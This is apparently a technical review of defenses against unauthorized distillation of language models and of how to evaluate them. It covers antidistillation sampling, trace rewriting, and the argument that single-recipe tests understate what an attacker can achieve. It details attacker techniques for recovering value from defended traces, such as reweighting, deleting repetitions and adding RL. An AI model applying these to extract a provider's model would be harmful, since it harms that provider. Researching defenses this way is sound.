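# Testing defenses against language model distillation with varied student training recipes

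## How anti-distillation defenses work and how they are usually tested

Distillation is the training of one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large language models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The technique works just as well for an outsider, who needs only a paid account to collect the teacher's text. A competitor can therefore acquire much of a model's ability for a fraction of what it cost to develop. Anti-distillation defenses are changes that the teacher's owner makes to the released text, or to the process that generates it, so that a student learns less from it while ordinary users still get correct and readable answers.

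### Distillation from text alone

The attacker first collects a set of prompts, such as several thousand math problems, then submits each one to the teacher and stores the response. If the teacher is a reasoning model, it also writes out a trace, its step-by-step working, before or with its answer. The trace is the most valuable part of the response because it contains a method for reaching the answer as well as the answer. The attacker then trains the student on the stored pairs of prompts and responses.

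That training usually takes the form of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to reproduce given example texts. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write out the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes, which in plain notation is

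loss = − Σᵢ Σₜ log P_student(token t of response i | prompt i, earlier tokens of response i).

Training therefore raises the probability the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote. Every token has the same weight in the sum, whether it belongs to the key step of a proof or to a "hmm".

Adjusting all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory, so many experiments instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student attempts problems itself, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The student doesn't need teacher text to copy, although a teacher can supply the problems or score the attempts.

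A teacher could also leak its logits, the numerical scores it computes for every token in the vocabulary before it picks one. A student that can match all of these scores learns more per position than one that has only the chosen token. Commercial interfaces often withhold logits, so most of the defenses below assume an attacker who has only text.

### Distillation campaigns against commercial models

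The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026). Anthropic attributed campaigns against its Claude models to three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which by its count had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Besides collecting answers to copy, the distillers had Claude grade responses for use in RL.

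The obvious reason for a provider to prevent distillation is money, but Anthropic puts more weight on safety and national security. It argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development, and that distillation undercuts American export controls on chips. The countermeasures it listed in February included model-level safeguards. These were meant to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for customers, which is a fair description of what an anti-distillation defense is supposed to do.

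In October Anthropic reported large gains, and it is easy to misread what they measure. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report, which ran as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), linked the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and gave the number of extracted reasoning tokens as 10 to 100 times lower than before, which is the same proportion in other words. Both figures concern quantity. A distiller who obtains one trace where there used to be a hundred may still learn as much from that one trace as ever, whereas the defenses described below let the distiller keep all hundred and try to make each of them a worse lesson. Quantity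 alone may not settle the matter, either. One percent of 16 million exchanges is 160,000, and Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, put the number of traces that a student needs for comparable reasoning ability in the tens of thousands. (The comparison is rough, since many of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February will not have contained a full trace.)

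### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced antidistillation sampling (ADS), the method that newer defenses are usually compared against. ADS changes how the teacher samples tokens and leaves its weights unchanged. A language model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next token, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the draws favor the most probable token. ADS adds a term to the probability calculation that estimates how much training on each token would harm a student.

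The defender cannot compute this harm for the real student, because nobody knows in advance which model an attacker will train. ADS therefore uses a proxy student, a stand-in model, to guess what would help or hurt the real one. If the proxy took a single fine-tuning step on one candidate token, its loss on a downstream task, such as predicting a large set of worked math solutions, would rise or fall slightly. If the loss would rise, the defender wants the teacher to produce that token more often.

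Doing this directly for every candidate token would take too much computation. Each token in the vocabulary would need its own gradient (the direction in which to move the model's weights) and its own pass over the whole downstream task, at every position of every response. Savani and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that, for a very small fine-tuning step, the change in downstream loss is proportional to the inner product of the gradient of the downstream loss and the gradient of the token's log-probability. The first gradient is the same for every token, so the defender can compute it once and store it. The inner product is also the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the proxy's weights move in the direction that makes the proxy worse at the task. The defender can estimate that rate for the entire vocabulary at once with just two copies of the proxy. The procedure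 runs as follows.

1. Compute g, the gradient of the proxy's downstream loss, once, before any sampling.
2. Make a second copy of the proxy with its weights shifted by a small amount ε along g. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. At each position, run both copies on the text so far and take the finite difference Δ = [log p_shifted proxy − log p_proxy] / ε for every token.
4. Draw the next token with probability proportional to exp[(1/τ) log p_teacher + λΔ].

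A token has a positive Δ if the worsened proxy gives it a higher probability than the original proxy does. The multiplier λ is the defense strength. A higher λ does more harm to the student but also to the teacher's own output. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary temperature sampling.

A toy example with a three-token vocabulary shows the trade-off. Suppose the teacher has written "She has $95," and the candidates for the next token are "so", "hence" and "fiber". The numbers are invented, with τ = 1, ε = 0.01 and Δ rounded to the nearest whole number.

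| Token | Teacher | Proxy | Shifted proxy | Δ | ADS at λ = 0.5 | ADS at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.594 | −1 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| hence | 0.29 | 0.300 | 0.303 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| fiber | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.103 | +3 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

At λ = 0.5, the calculation multiplies 0.70 by e^(−0.5), 0.29 by e^(0.5) and 0.01 by e^(1.5), which gives 0.425, 0.478 and 0.045, and then divides each by their sum. The harmful but sensible "hence" becomes more likely than "so", and a reader would not notice the change. At λ = 2, the penalty outweighs the teacher's preferences, and the most likely continuation is nonsense.

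Something similar happens in practice. In the sample traces that Savani and colleagues published, when the teacher's accuracy was 82.0%, the trace was fluent apart from one or two stray words near the end. At 70.8%, the trace began by repeating "fiber" and refusing to help with painting charges, then reached a correct solution. At 28.4%, most of the trace was incoherent text in two languages. The λ values for these samples ranged from about 0.0025 to 0.0065, far below the toy example's. But λ multiplies a quantity whose size depends on the proxy and the downstream task, so a value copied from one setup to another means very little.

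The published ADS algorithm uses the one-sided difference above, while *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a two-sided version that shifts the proxy both ways along g. Both versions require two passes through the proxy for each generated token. The size of ε needs to be checked on the actual model, because rounding error dominates if it is too small and the approximation becomes inaccurate if it is too large. Savani and colleagues settled on 0.0001. The teacher and proxy must share a vocabulary because the formula adds their terms token by token, but the student can use a different one.

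### Other places to intervene

A defender can also build the effect into the teacher's weights. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal state into scores over the vocabulary. The training objective combines ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the teacher accurate, with an adversarial term that pushes its token probabilities away from those of one or more proxy students. A mask switches off the adversarial term on the tokens of the final answer, so the distortion falls on the reasoning. Retraining takes 100 steps and adds no computation to generation. The defense works with any sampling method and could even protect a model whose weights the owner releases. However, changing its strength requires training the layer again, and the workable range is narrow. With a weight of 0.00003 on the adversarial term, the teacher stayed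 strong, but at 0.0001 both teacher and student collapsed to near zero. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) takes a related approach. It trains a small add-on that encodes an ADS-like push in the teacher's scores, so the proxy is needed only during training.

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense against attackers who can see the teacher's scores. It multiplies the score vector by a trained matrix, which is meant to reduce the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y), a measure of how much the scores Z reveal about the input X beyond what the correct next token Y already reveals. Fang and colleagues prove that no such matrix can increase this quantity, but a matrix that changes nothing also meets that guarantee, so any reduction depends on the training. The training keeps the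 correct token's score high and turns the gradients that a surrogate student would receive as far as possible from the original ones. In the limiting case, where the scores carry nothing except the correct token, distillation from scores becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. That would be a success against an attacker who matches scores, but an attacker who uses only text could distill the teacher about as well as before. An evaluator should therefore not assume that results from one setting apply to the other.

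Product-of-Experts sampling, from *The Distillation Game* (2026), intervenes at the same point as ADS with a simpler rule. It draws each token from a geometric mixture of teacher and proxy student, with probability proportional to exp{(1/τ)[(1 − γ) log p_teacher + γ log p_proxy]}, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With the toy numbers above and γ = 0.5, the three tokens get probabilities of about 0.66, 0.30 and 0.03. The calculation needs no gradient, and a token with very low probability under either model stays fairly unlikely, which should help against gibberish. The method plausibly works because the mixed text is closer to what a student would have written unaided, so the student has less to learn from it. DOGe instead pushes the teacher away from the proxy, which can hinder a student by making the text hard to imitate.

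Another group of methods rewrites the trace after it is complete. Ma and colleagues give the teacher's trace to an assistant model with an instruction to keep the answer and the meaning but make the text less useful for training. In their best variant, another model proposes many such instructions, and the defender keeps those that most harm proxy students trained on the results. They also tried a more principled method, which uses gradients to shift the numerical representations of the tokens in a harmful direction before converting them back to words, but it performed worse. With the optimized instruction, student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, and by about 22% on MATH, a set of competition problems. However, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion.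 Ma and colleagues attribute the teacher's improvement to the rewriter correcting its mistakes, but a provider whose best model is the teacher has no stronger model to do the rewriting.

PART, the method of Ding and colleagues, makes lighter edits to reasoning traces, based on a specific theory of what students learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens to which the student assigns low probability produce the largest updates. In reasoning traces, many of these tokens are self-talk, such as "hmm" and "wait", that carries almost no content. PART deletes this self-talk. It also moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. Human readers can still follow the argument, but a student that imitates this order has to produce each conclusion before working it out. A model with 1.5 billion parameters does the rewriting, which adds about 4% computation relative to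 a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. The effect is milder than the one Ma and colleagues report. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.88 instead of 54.17 on AIME 2024, a competition math exam. But most participants in a small survey, with 31 completed questionnaires, judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, corrupt the style of the teacher's reasoning as it is generated. Their method is meant to avoid the nonsensical tokens and stray translated words that sometimes appeared when they reproduced ADS and DOGe, since these can give the defense away. They first collect pairs of responses to the same prompts, one plain and one in a target style, and average the difference in the teacher's internal activations. During generation, they add this average, scaled to the size of the current activation,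 to steer the teacher toward the style. The four styles are an informal scratchpad, a digression into an irrelevant problem, a false start that the text later corrects, and dense jargon. A keyed random choice selects the style for each request. Only users whom a detector has flagged as malicious get the altered text. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume this detector exists, and their experiments measure what happens after it flags a user. A provider's overall benefit would also depend on how many distillers the detector misses and how many honest customers it wrongly flags.

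*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) links the randomness behind responses to similar questions from different accounts. It does not alter any single response, but a distiller who spreads a campaign over many accounts collects data that is less varied than it appears. Anyone with only one account, whether a customer or a distiller, gets what the undefended teacher would have given. An evaluator who collects the training data through a single account would therefore wrongly conclude that the method does nothing.

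The bluntest defense, which commercial providers already use, is to summarize the reasoning trace or withhold it. The student then has much less to imitate, but customers also have much less to go on when they want to check the reasoning. Ding and colleagues could match 91% of the pieces of the original traces to the released text after PART's rewriting and 18% after summarizing. Withholding a trace also gives distillers a reason to try to obtain it in other ways. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign.

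### The usual test

Researchers test these defenses by playing the attacker. They take a public benchmark with separate training and test questions and put each training question to the defended teacher once. They fine-tune a student on the responses once, with one group of settings, and report its accuracy on the test questions. They then do the same with the undefended teacher and compare the two students, while checking that the defended teacher still answers correctly. The student in this test is passive, meaning that it trains on the unedited responses with every example weighted equally, and nobody adjusts its student recipe (the choice of model, the treatment of the text, the data mixture, the training method and settings) in response to the defense.

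In the original ADS experiment, which set the pattern for later tests, Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy student and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, and measured accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. The student and proxy belong to different model families, so the experiment tests whether harm the defender computed on one architecture carries over to another, but only for one pair of models, each with about 3 billion parameters. The fine-tuning used LoRA with rank 128, a learning rate of 0.0005, a batch size of 32 and four passes over the data.

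A defense that makes the teacher much less accurate will also harm the student, so Savani and colleagues compared ADS with temperature sampling, which degrades traces simply by raising τ. Varying λ for ADS and τ for the baseline gives two curves of student accuracy against teacher accuracy. With ADS, the student fell below its pre-distillation accuracy while the teacher still scored 70%, whereas with temperature sampling the teacher had to drop to 20% before the student fell that far. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports the same trade-off at another point. Where the teacher's accuracy has decreased by about 20%, ADS reduces the student's by about 40%, and temperature sampling reduces it only slightly.

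Savani and colleagues added a second control that later work could usefully copy. They took the Δ values that ADS had computed, shuffled them among the tokens, flipped signs at random, and sampled with the result. The scrambled perturbations are the same size as the originals but carry no information about what would harm a student, so comparing this control with ADS separates damage caused by the proxy's gradient from damage that any noise of that size would cause. They describe the control as a strong baseline.

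These are respectable results, but a teacher at 70% has lost a good deal of accuracy, more than most providers would give up for every customer to hinder a few. DOGe seemed to avoid this tradeoff. With the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, Li and colleagues found that the defended teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on ARC, a test of science questions, while a small Gemma student lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 31.7 on ARC. They tried several students from different families, more than the original ADS experiment did, but every run used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much a student's score would vary between training runs.

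Their baseline is also unclear. In their description of the metrics, it is a student that learned from the undefended teacher, but in the caption to their main results, it is the unmodified pre-trained model, which has not learned from any teacher. Readers need to know which one the numbers use, because a drop from the first baseline means that the defense removed some of the benefit of distillation, while a drop from the second means that the attacker would have done better not to distill, which is a much stronger result.

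## What a result from one student recipe can prove

A provider who is deciding whether to deploy a defense needs to know how good a student an attacker could end up with. An attacker who has collected the text can try several student recipes and keep whichever student scores highest. Let S(r) be the score of a student trained on the defended text with recipe r, and let R be the set of recipes open to the attacker. "The defense works" is then a claim that

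best score = max S(r), over all r in R

is low. The usual test measures S for a single recipe in R. The best score must be at least that high, and it may be much higher. So the test gives a lower bound, whereas the provider needs an upper one.

If the simple student scores well, the defense has failed, since an attacker needs only one recipe that works, but a low score shows only that the defense worked against that recipe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for image classifiers, where one successful attack refutes a defense but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

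A better recipe can produce a much stronger student from the same traces. In *The Distillation Game*, a passive student trained on GSM8K traces from ADS reached 34%, while a student trained with more weight on the traces that seemed most useful reached 52%. The 34% was a valid measurement of the passive recipe, but a competent attacker would have improved on that recipe.

Some papers build the single recipe into the problem itself. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) sets the goal of anti-distillation as minimizing the performance of "the" student that supervised fine-tuning produces from the defended text. A method could achieve this goal completely and still leave a better score within easy reach. *The Distillation Game* instead defines the problem as a contest between two players:

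min over released teachers, max over training distributions, of the average value v(x, y).

Here v(x, y) is how useful response y to prompt x is to a student. The defender may change the teacher's output by at most ε, so that it stays useful to customers. The attacker may shift training weight among the released responses by at most ρ. Both limits use KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A passive student does not reweight, so ρ = 0. Even this formulation covers only attackers who reweight, so the paper treats the leakage it measured as a lower bound.

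R also needs a limit, because an attacker with unlimited means could train a rival model without the teacher. A defender may reasonably aim only to make distillation more expensive, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe their style-switching method as a deterrent that raises the attacker's costs. That claim is still about a maximum over the recipes an attacker can afford, so a test of it has to state the attacker's budget.

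### When a more elaborate recipe does worse

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested several defenses against the simplest attacker and argued that more sophisticated attackers "can only improve" on the result. This is true of attackers because they can always go back to the simple recipe if their additions don't help, so adding options to R never lowers the maximum. But an evaluator who replaces the simple recipe with an elaborate one may get a lower score.

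*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* gives an example in which deleting repeated passages from ADS traces helped the student considerably, but also deleting tokens to which the student assigned low probability gave a worse student than deleting repetitions alone. This may be because a small model can learn a lot from some of these tokens. Requerying prompts that the teacher got wrong has a different drawback, which is that when the number of queries is fixed, each retry leaves one fewer query for new prompts.

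Reweighting can also lower the student's score. On undefended GSM8K text in *The Distillation Game*, the score fell from about 57.2% to 56.7%. In a later run with new traces, the reweighted student scored 56.2%, against 58.0% for a student that weighted every trace equally. The paper proves that its weighting rule is the attacker's best response, but only as measured by the estimated value v. In the experiments, v comes from the gradient of the student's loss, which predicts the effect of a small training step. The proof does not guarantee a higher test score after three passes over the data.

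An evaluator should therefore keep the simple recipe in the comparison and report the best score across all recipes. The evaluator must choose among recipes using separate validation questions, since choosing on the test questions would overstate the attacker's success. Choosing the best recipe also assumes that the attacker can tell a good student from a bad one, which is easy in math and harder in open-ended writing.

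A poor result from an elaborate recipe is also a reason to look for mistakes. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. For instance, if an attack that takes many small steps does worse than one that takes a single step, the longer attack has probably got stuck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them. A reweighted student that does badly at one learning rate is weak evidence for a defense until the evaluator has tried a few other rates.

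### Protection and distillation gain

How much a defense achieves depends on three scores, which the evaluator has to obtain under each recipe, with the same questions and the same scoring:

- N, the score that the attacker reaches with no teacher text
- U, the score after using undefended teacher text
- D, the score after using defended teacher text

Two quantities follow from them:

protection = U − D

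distillation gain = U − N for undefended text, and D − N for defended text.

Protection is therefore the gain from undefended text minus the gain from defended text. It measures how much of the attacker's gain the defense removes, while D − N measures how much the attacker still gains from the teacher. Savani and colleagues include reducing both quantities in the aims of ADS without separating them. They want training on the defended text to bring no improvement (D ≤ N), but their formal criterion requires only that the student be worse than one trained on ordinary samples (D < U).

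The difference matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a provider tests one defense on three students, with these invented scores:

| Student | N | U | D | Protection | Gain, undefended | Gain, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Strong | 80 | 80 | 79 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Protection is 30 points for both the weak and the average student. But the defended text still raises the weak student's score from 10 to 50, so its owner has good reason to keep collecting it, while the average student gains nothing from it. For the strong student, U and D differ by one point. This is no evidence for or against the defense, because undefended text doesn't improve this student either, which leaves no gain for the defense to remove. An evaluator who looked only at U and D might wrongly call the defense useless. A test can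 show that a defense has failed only if the student could have learned something from the undefended text.

If D falls below N, the attacker can discard the text and settle for N. Protection beyond U − N then helps the provider only against an attacker who notices too late. Ngo and Chattopadhyay rely on this delay, expecting a distiller to pay to collect plausible but harmful text and discover the problem only after training.

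N is the hardest score to settle because it depends on what the attacker would have done without the traces. *The Distillation Game* includes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B learned from the traces of commercial models. On MATH, the untuned student scored 1.01%, a student trained only on questions and final answers scored 11.25%, and one trained on traces from a Gemini model scored 12.09%. The Gemini traces therefore added 11 points over the untuned student but less than 1 point over the student trained only on questions and answers. The untuned student's low score is probably due as much to not giving answers in the expected format as to weak math. On GSM8K, the choice between these two baselines hardly matters, since the corresponding scores were 0.76%, 3.43% and 51.75%.

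An attacker could also skip the teacher and use RL. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that distillation followed by RL beat either method alone, although RL alone beat distillation alone for almost every model they tried. If the attacker would use RL anyway, all three scores should include it. Comparing distillation alone with RL alone would make the gain from teacher text look negative when it is positive. When Javaheri and colleagues trained every student with RL, those that had first learned from mildly defended ADS text still scored higher than the one that had used only RL.

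The lower-bound argument applies to D but not to protection, U − D, because a better recipe can raise U as well. Suppose a simple recipe gives U = 50 and D = 45, and a better one gives U = 80 and D = 60. The attacker's score on defended text rises by 15 points, yet protection grows from 5 to 20. The effects Jiang measured are therefore not guaranteed to be upper bounds on protection, although he suggests they are. In *The Distillation Game*, by contrast, the protection from ADS fell from 23 points with the passive student to 5 with the reweighted one, because reweighting helped greatly on defended text and not at all on undefended text.

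### DistillGuard, a careful test with one recipe

Jiang's experiment, published in March 2026, is one of the more orderly comparisons of simple defenses. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode turned off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher responded once to each of 3,000 math problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang stored these responses and applied every defense to the same set, so random variation in the teacher's output could not account for differences between students. Jiang trained all the students the same way, using LoRA with rank 16, a learning rate of 0.0002 and three passes over the data.

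Three of the nine defense settings had another model paraphrase the responses, lightly or heavily, and three replaced a share of the responses with deliberately wrong ones. One removed the reasoning and kept only the final answer, and the other two cut responses off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. Jiang then tested the students on MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 Python programming problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10).

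Jiang summarizes the results with two ratios for each benchmark:

distillation effectiveness = student's score after defended text / student's score after undefended text

distillation cost = 1 − (defended teacher's score / undefended teacher's score).

A good defense has low distillation effectiveness, meaning the student learns little, and low distillation cost, meaning customers lose little. In the notation used above, distillation effectiveness is D/U. Because this ratio leaves out N, it is 0.625 for both the weak student and the average student in the invented example, even though one gains 40 points from the defended text and the other gains nothing.

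Of the 27 effectiveness ratios, 26 were between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception was 0.46, for math with the reasoning removed. The scores for the six settings without deliberate errors were as follows:

| Student's training text | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MT-Bench | Average distillation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 94.5 | 8.04 | n/a |
| Undefended | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 0 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.030 |
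| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.034 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 0.070 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.311 |
| First 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.046 |
| First 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.014 |

Jiang concludes that most of these defenses are ineffective even against a naive attacker. The scores in the top row, which he gives in an appendix, undermine that conclusion. Before any training, the student solved 68.4% of the math problems and 94.5% of the programming problems. After training on undefended text, it solved 67.8% and 91.5%, so the distillation gain was slightly negative on both. The gain on MT-Bench was 0.16 points, and the judge was the same model as the untrained student.

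Jiang acknowledges that distillation brought only marginal benefit, and attributes this to the student being capable and from the same family as the teacher. But this weakens the test of the defenses more than he allows, because paraphrasing could hardly remove a gain in math that didn't exist. Its ratio near 1 is therefore almost no evidence of how it would affect a student with something to learn. The small differences between settings are not informative either. Each student was trained once, with one random seed, and a score near 68% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone. That would explain why the student did better under heavy paraphrasing than under light paraphrasing.

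The large drop from removing the reasoning is real, but it isn't much of a success for the defense. Protection was 36 points, and the student ended 37 points below where it started. An attacker who noticed this would keep the untrained student, which scored 68.4%, slightly better than the one trained on undefended text. The result does show that training on bare answers can damage a model that used to work through problems step by step.

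Removing the reasoning also reduced the teacher's own math score, from 78.4% to 12.6%. The defense acts on a finished response, so the teacher's final answer should have been as accurate as before. Jiang's procedure finds that answer by searching for markers such as an equals sign or the words "the answer is", and a likely explanation is that it often picked out the wrong fragment. If the same fragments went into the training data, the student learned from many wrong answers as well as from answers without reasoning, and the 31.4% doesn't separate the two effects.

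### Precedents from adversarial machine learning

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misclassify it. Attackers usually find such changes by following the gradient of the model's loss. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on making this gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step that has no derivative. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attack failed to find them. Attackers could often find them by replacing that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. With this and similar changes to the attack, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially.

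Researchers then began to test their own defenses against adaptive attacks, but this helped less than one might expect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defenses whose developers had tried to evaluate them this way, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. This suggests that adding one standard adaptive student to the usual test of a distillation defense would improve the test but not make it sufficient.

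The same pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards or its user's wishes. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. A few defenses for image classifiers have held up, including training on adversarial examples, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says they scale poorly to large models and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

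Distillation involves the same order of moves. The provider must commit to a defense before releasing the text and cannot take the text back. The attacker can then work on it in private for as long as necessary, using methods that may not have existed when the provider chose the defense. Defenses against distillation also resemble the ones that failed, because researchers design them around a particular training procedure and then test them with much the same procedure.

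The analogy with adversarial attacks is weaker in other respects. Testing an attack on an image classifier takes some gradient steps and shows immediately whether it works, whereas each of Jiang's experiments took about 15 hours on one GPU. A large laboratory can do many such runs, but the slow search limits smaller attackers and most academic evaluators. Success in distillation is also a matter of degree. A jailbreak needs only one harmful response, while a student has to improve across a range of questions. A defense that holds the student's score to 50 instead of 80 may be well worth having, even though it hasn't stopped distillation.

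The most important difference between distillation defenses and the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke is that a distillation defense can remove information. The image defenses left the harmful inputs in place, and some distillation defenses similarly leave good reasoning in place among useless text. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, the stronger ADS settings pushed students below their undistilled accuracy, but once the attacker deleted repetitions, students finished above it at every setting that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. If the reasoning is missing from the text, however, cleaning can't recover it, and the attacker has to reconstruct it or do without. In the experiments of Javaheri and colleagues, the harm from the strongest ADS setting persisted after RL, apparently because the traces had become so bad that students could learn little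 from them. At that setting, the teacher also lost 86% of its accuracy.

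## Setting the defense's strength and the attacker's access before training any student

The strength of the defense and the attacker's access to the teacher determine what text the attacker has to work with. An evaluator should set both before training any student. Once the students' scores are in, the evaluator can too easily pick a strength that makes the defense look good, or a number of queries that makes it look bad, and justify the choice afterwards.

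### A strength that a provider would accept

Almost any defense can make a student perform badly if the provider sets it strong enough, so a low student score means little without the teacher's score at the same setting. The sensible order is to decide how much teacher performance the provider would give up, find the strongest setting within that limit, and keep it fixed while training students.

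Researchers have set this limit at quite different levels. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* counts ADS as usable as long as the teacher keeps 70% accuracy on GSM8K, which allows a loss of up to 20 points, enough to roughly triple the number of wrong answers. This limit favors the defense, which makes sense in a paper that attacks it, because an attack that succeeds at settings too strong to deploy will probably succeed at milder ones. A paper meant to show that a defense works needs a stricter limit.

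*The Distillation Game* made its main comparisons at settings closer to what a provider might tolerate. ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.2% to 82.1%, which means 40% more wrong answers. On MATH it lowered the teacher's accuracy only from 61.8% to 61.2%, and a passive student scored 9.0% instead of 15.2%. However, generating traces with ADS took 3.9 times as long as without a defense on MATH, and 2.9 times as long on GSM8K. For Product-of-Experts sampling, the figures were 2.3 and 1.6. A provider that pays for the computation may well mind the extra time more than the loss of 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on MATH.

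The limit also has to be large enough to measure. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, a score near 82% has a standard error of about 1 point, so an evaluator can't distinguish a half-point loss from no loss with one pass through the test.

Testing a defense at several strengths is better than testing it at one, even if that one is well chosen. An evaluator can compare two defenses fairly only when the teacher is equally accurate under both, and settings chosen separately rarely meet that condition. Plotting student accuracy against teacher accuracy for each defense lets the evaluator compare them at the same teacher accuracy. It also lets readers with a different tolerance for lost teacher accuracy find the result that applies to them. *The Distillation Game* tested nine strengths of each defense on GSM8K and seven on MATH.

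A curve also guards against odd results at a single setting. When the same researchers regenerated their GSM8K traces for a later experiment, the teacher's accuracy under Product-of-Experts sampling was 83.5% at γ = 0.70. In the first experiment, it was lower, at 81.6%, with the nominally weaker γ = 0.65. The gap is about four standard errors, so the two runs probably differed in some way that γ doesn't capture.

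Changing the proxy student makes the number even less reliable as a label. The main experiments in *The Distillation Game* used a proxy with 3 billion parameters. The researchers then replaced it with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and left the teacher and the final student alone:

| Defense and proxy size | Strength | Teacher (%) | Passive student (%) | Reweighted student (%) |
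|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS, 3B | λ = 0.052 | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 |
| ADS, 1.5B | λ = 0.052 | 21.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ADS, 1.5B | λ = 0.027 | 81.6 | 39.8 | 51.7 |
| Product-of-Experts, 3B | γ = 0.65 | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Product-of-Experts, 1.5B | γ = 0.65 | 78.0 | 45.2 | 52.9 |

Keeping λ = 0.052 with the smaller proxy reduced the teacher's accuracy under ADS to 21.42%. The students did so badly that their results alone would make ADS look like a nearly perfect defense. Roughly halving λ brought the teacher back to 81.56%, and the students recovered too. The scale of λ depends on the proxy, so λ must be retuned for each new proxy. Product-of-Experts sampling remained usable without retuning, perhaps because γ only sets the proportions in which two probability distributions mix. It still got worse with the smaller proxy, as the teacher became less accurate and the students improved.

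The effect of a given λ on the teacher also depends on the benchmark. In *The Distillation Game*, ADS at λ = 0.08 lowered the teacher's MATH score by 0.6 points. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) used the same teacher, 3B proxy and λ on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test of knowledge and reasoning, and the teacher's score fell by 9.6 points. An evaluator should therefore recalibrate the defense's strength after any change to the teacher, proxy, benchmark or sampling settings, using prompts that appear in neither the students' training data nor the final test.

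### Correct answers in useless text

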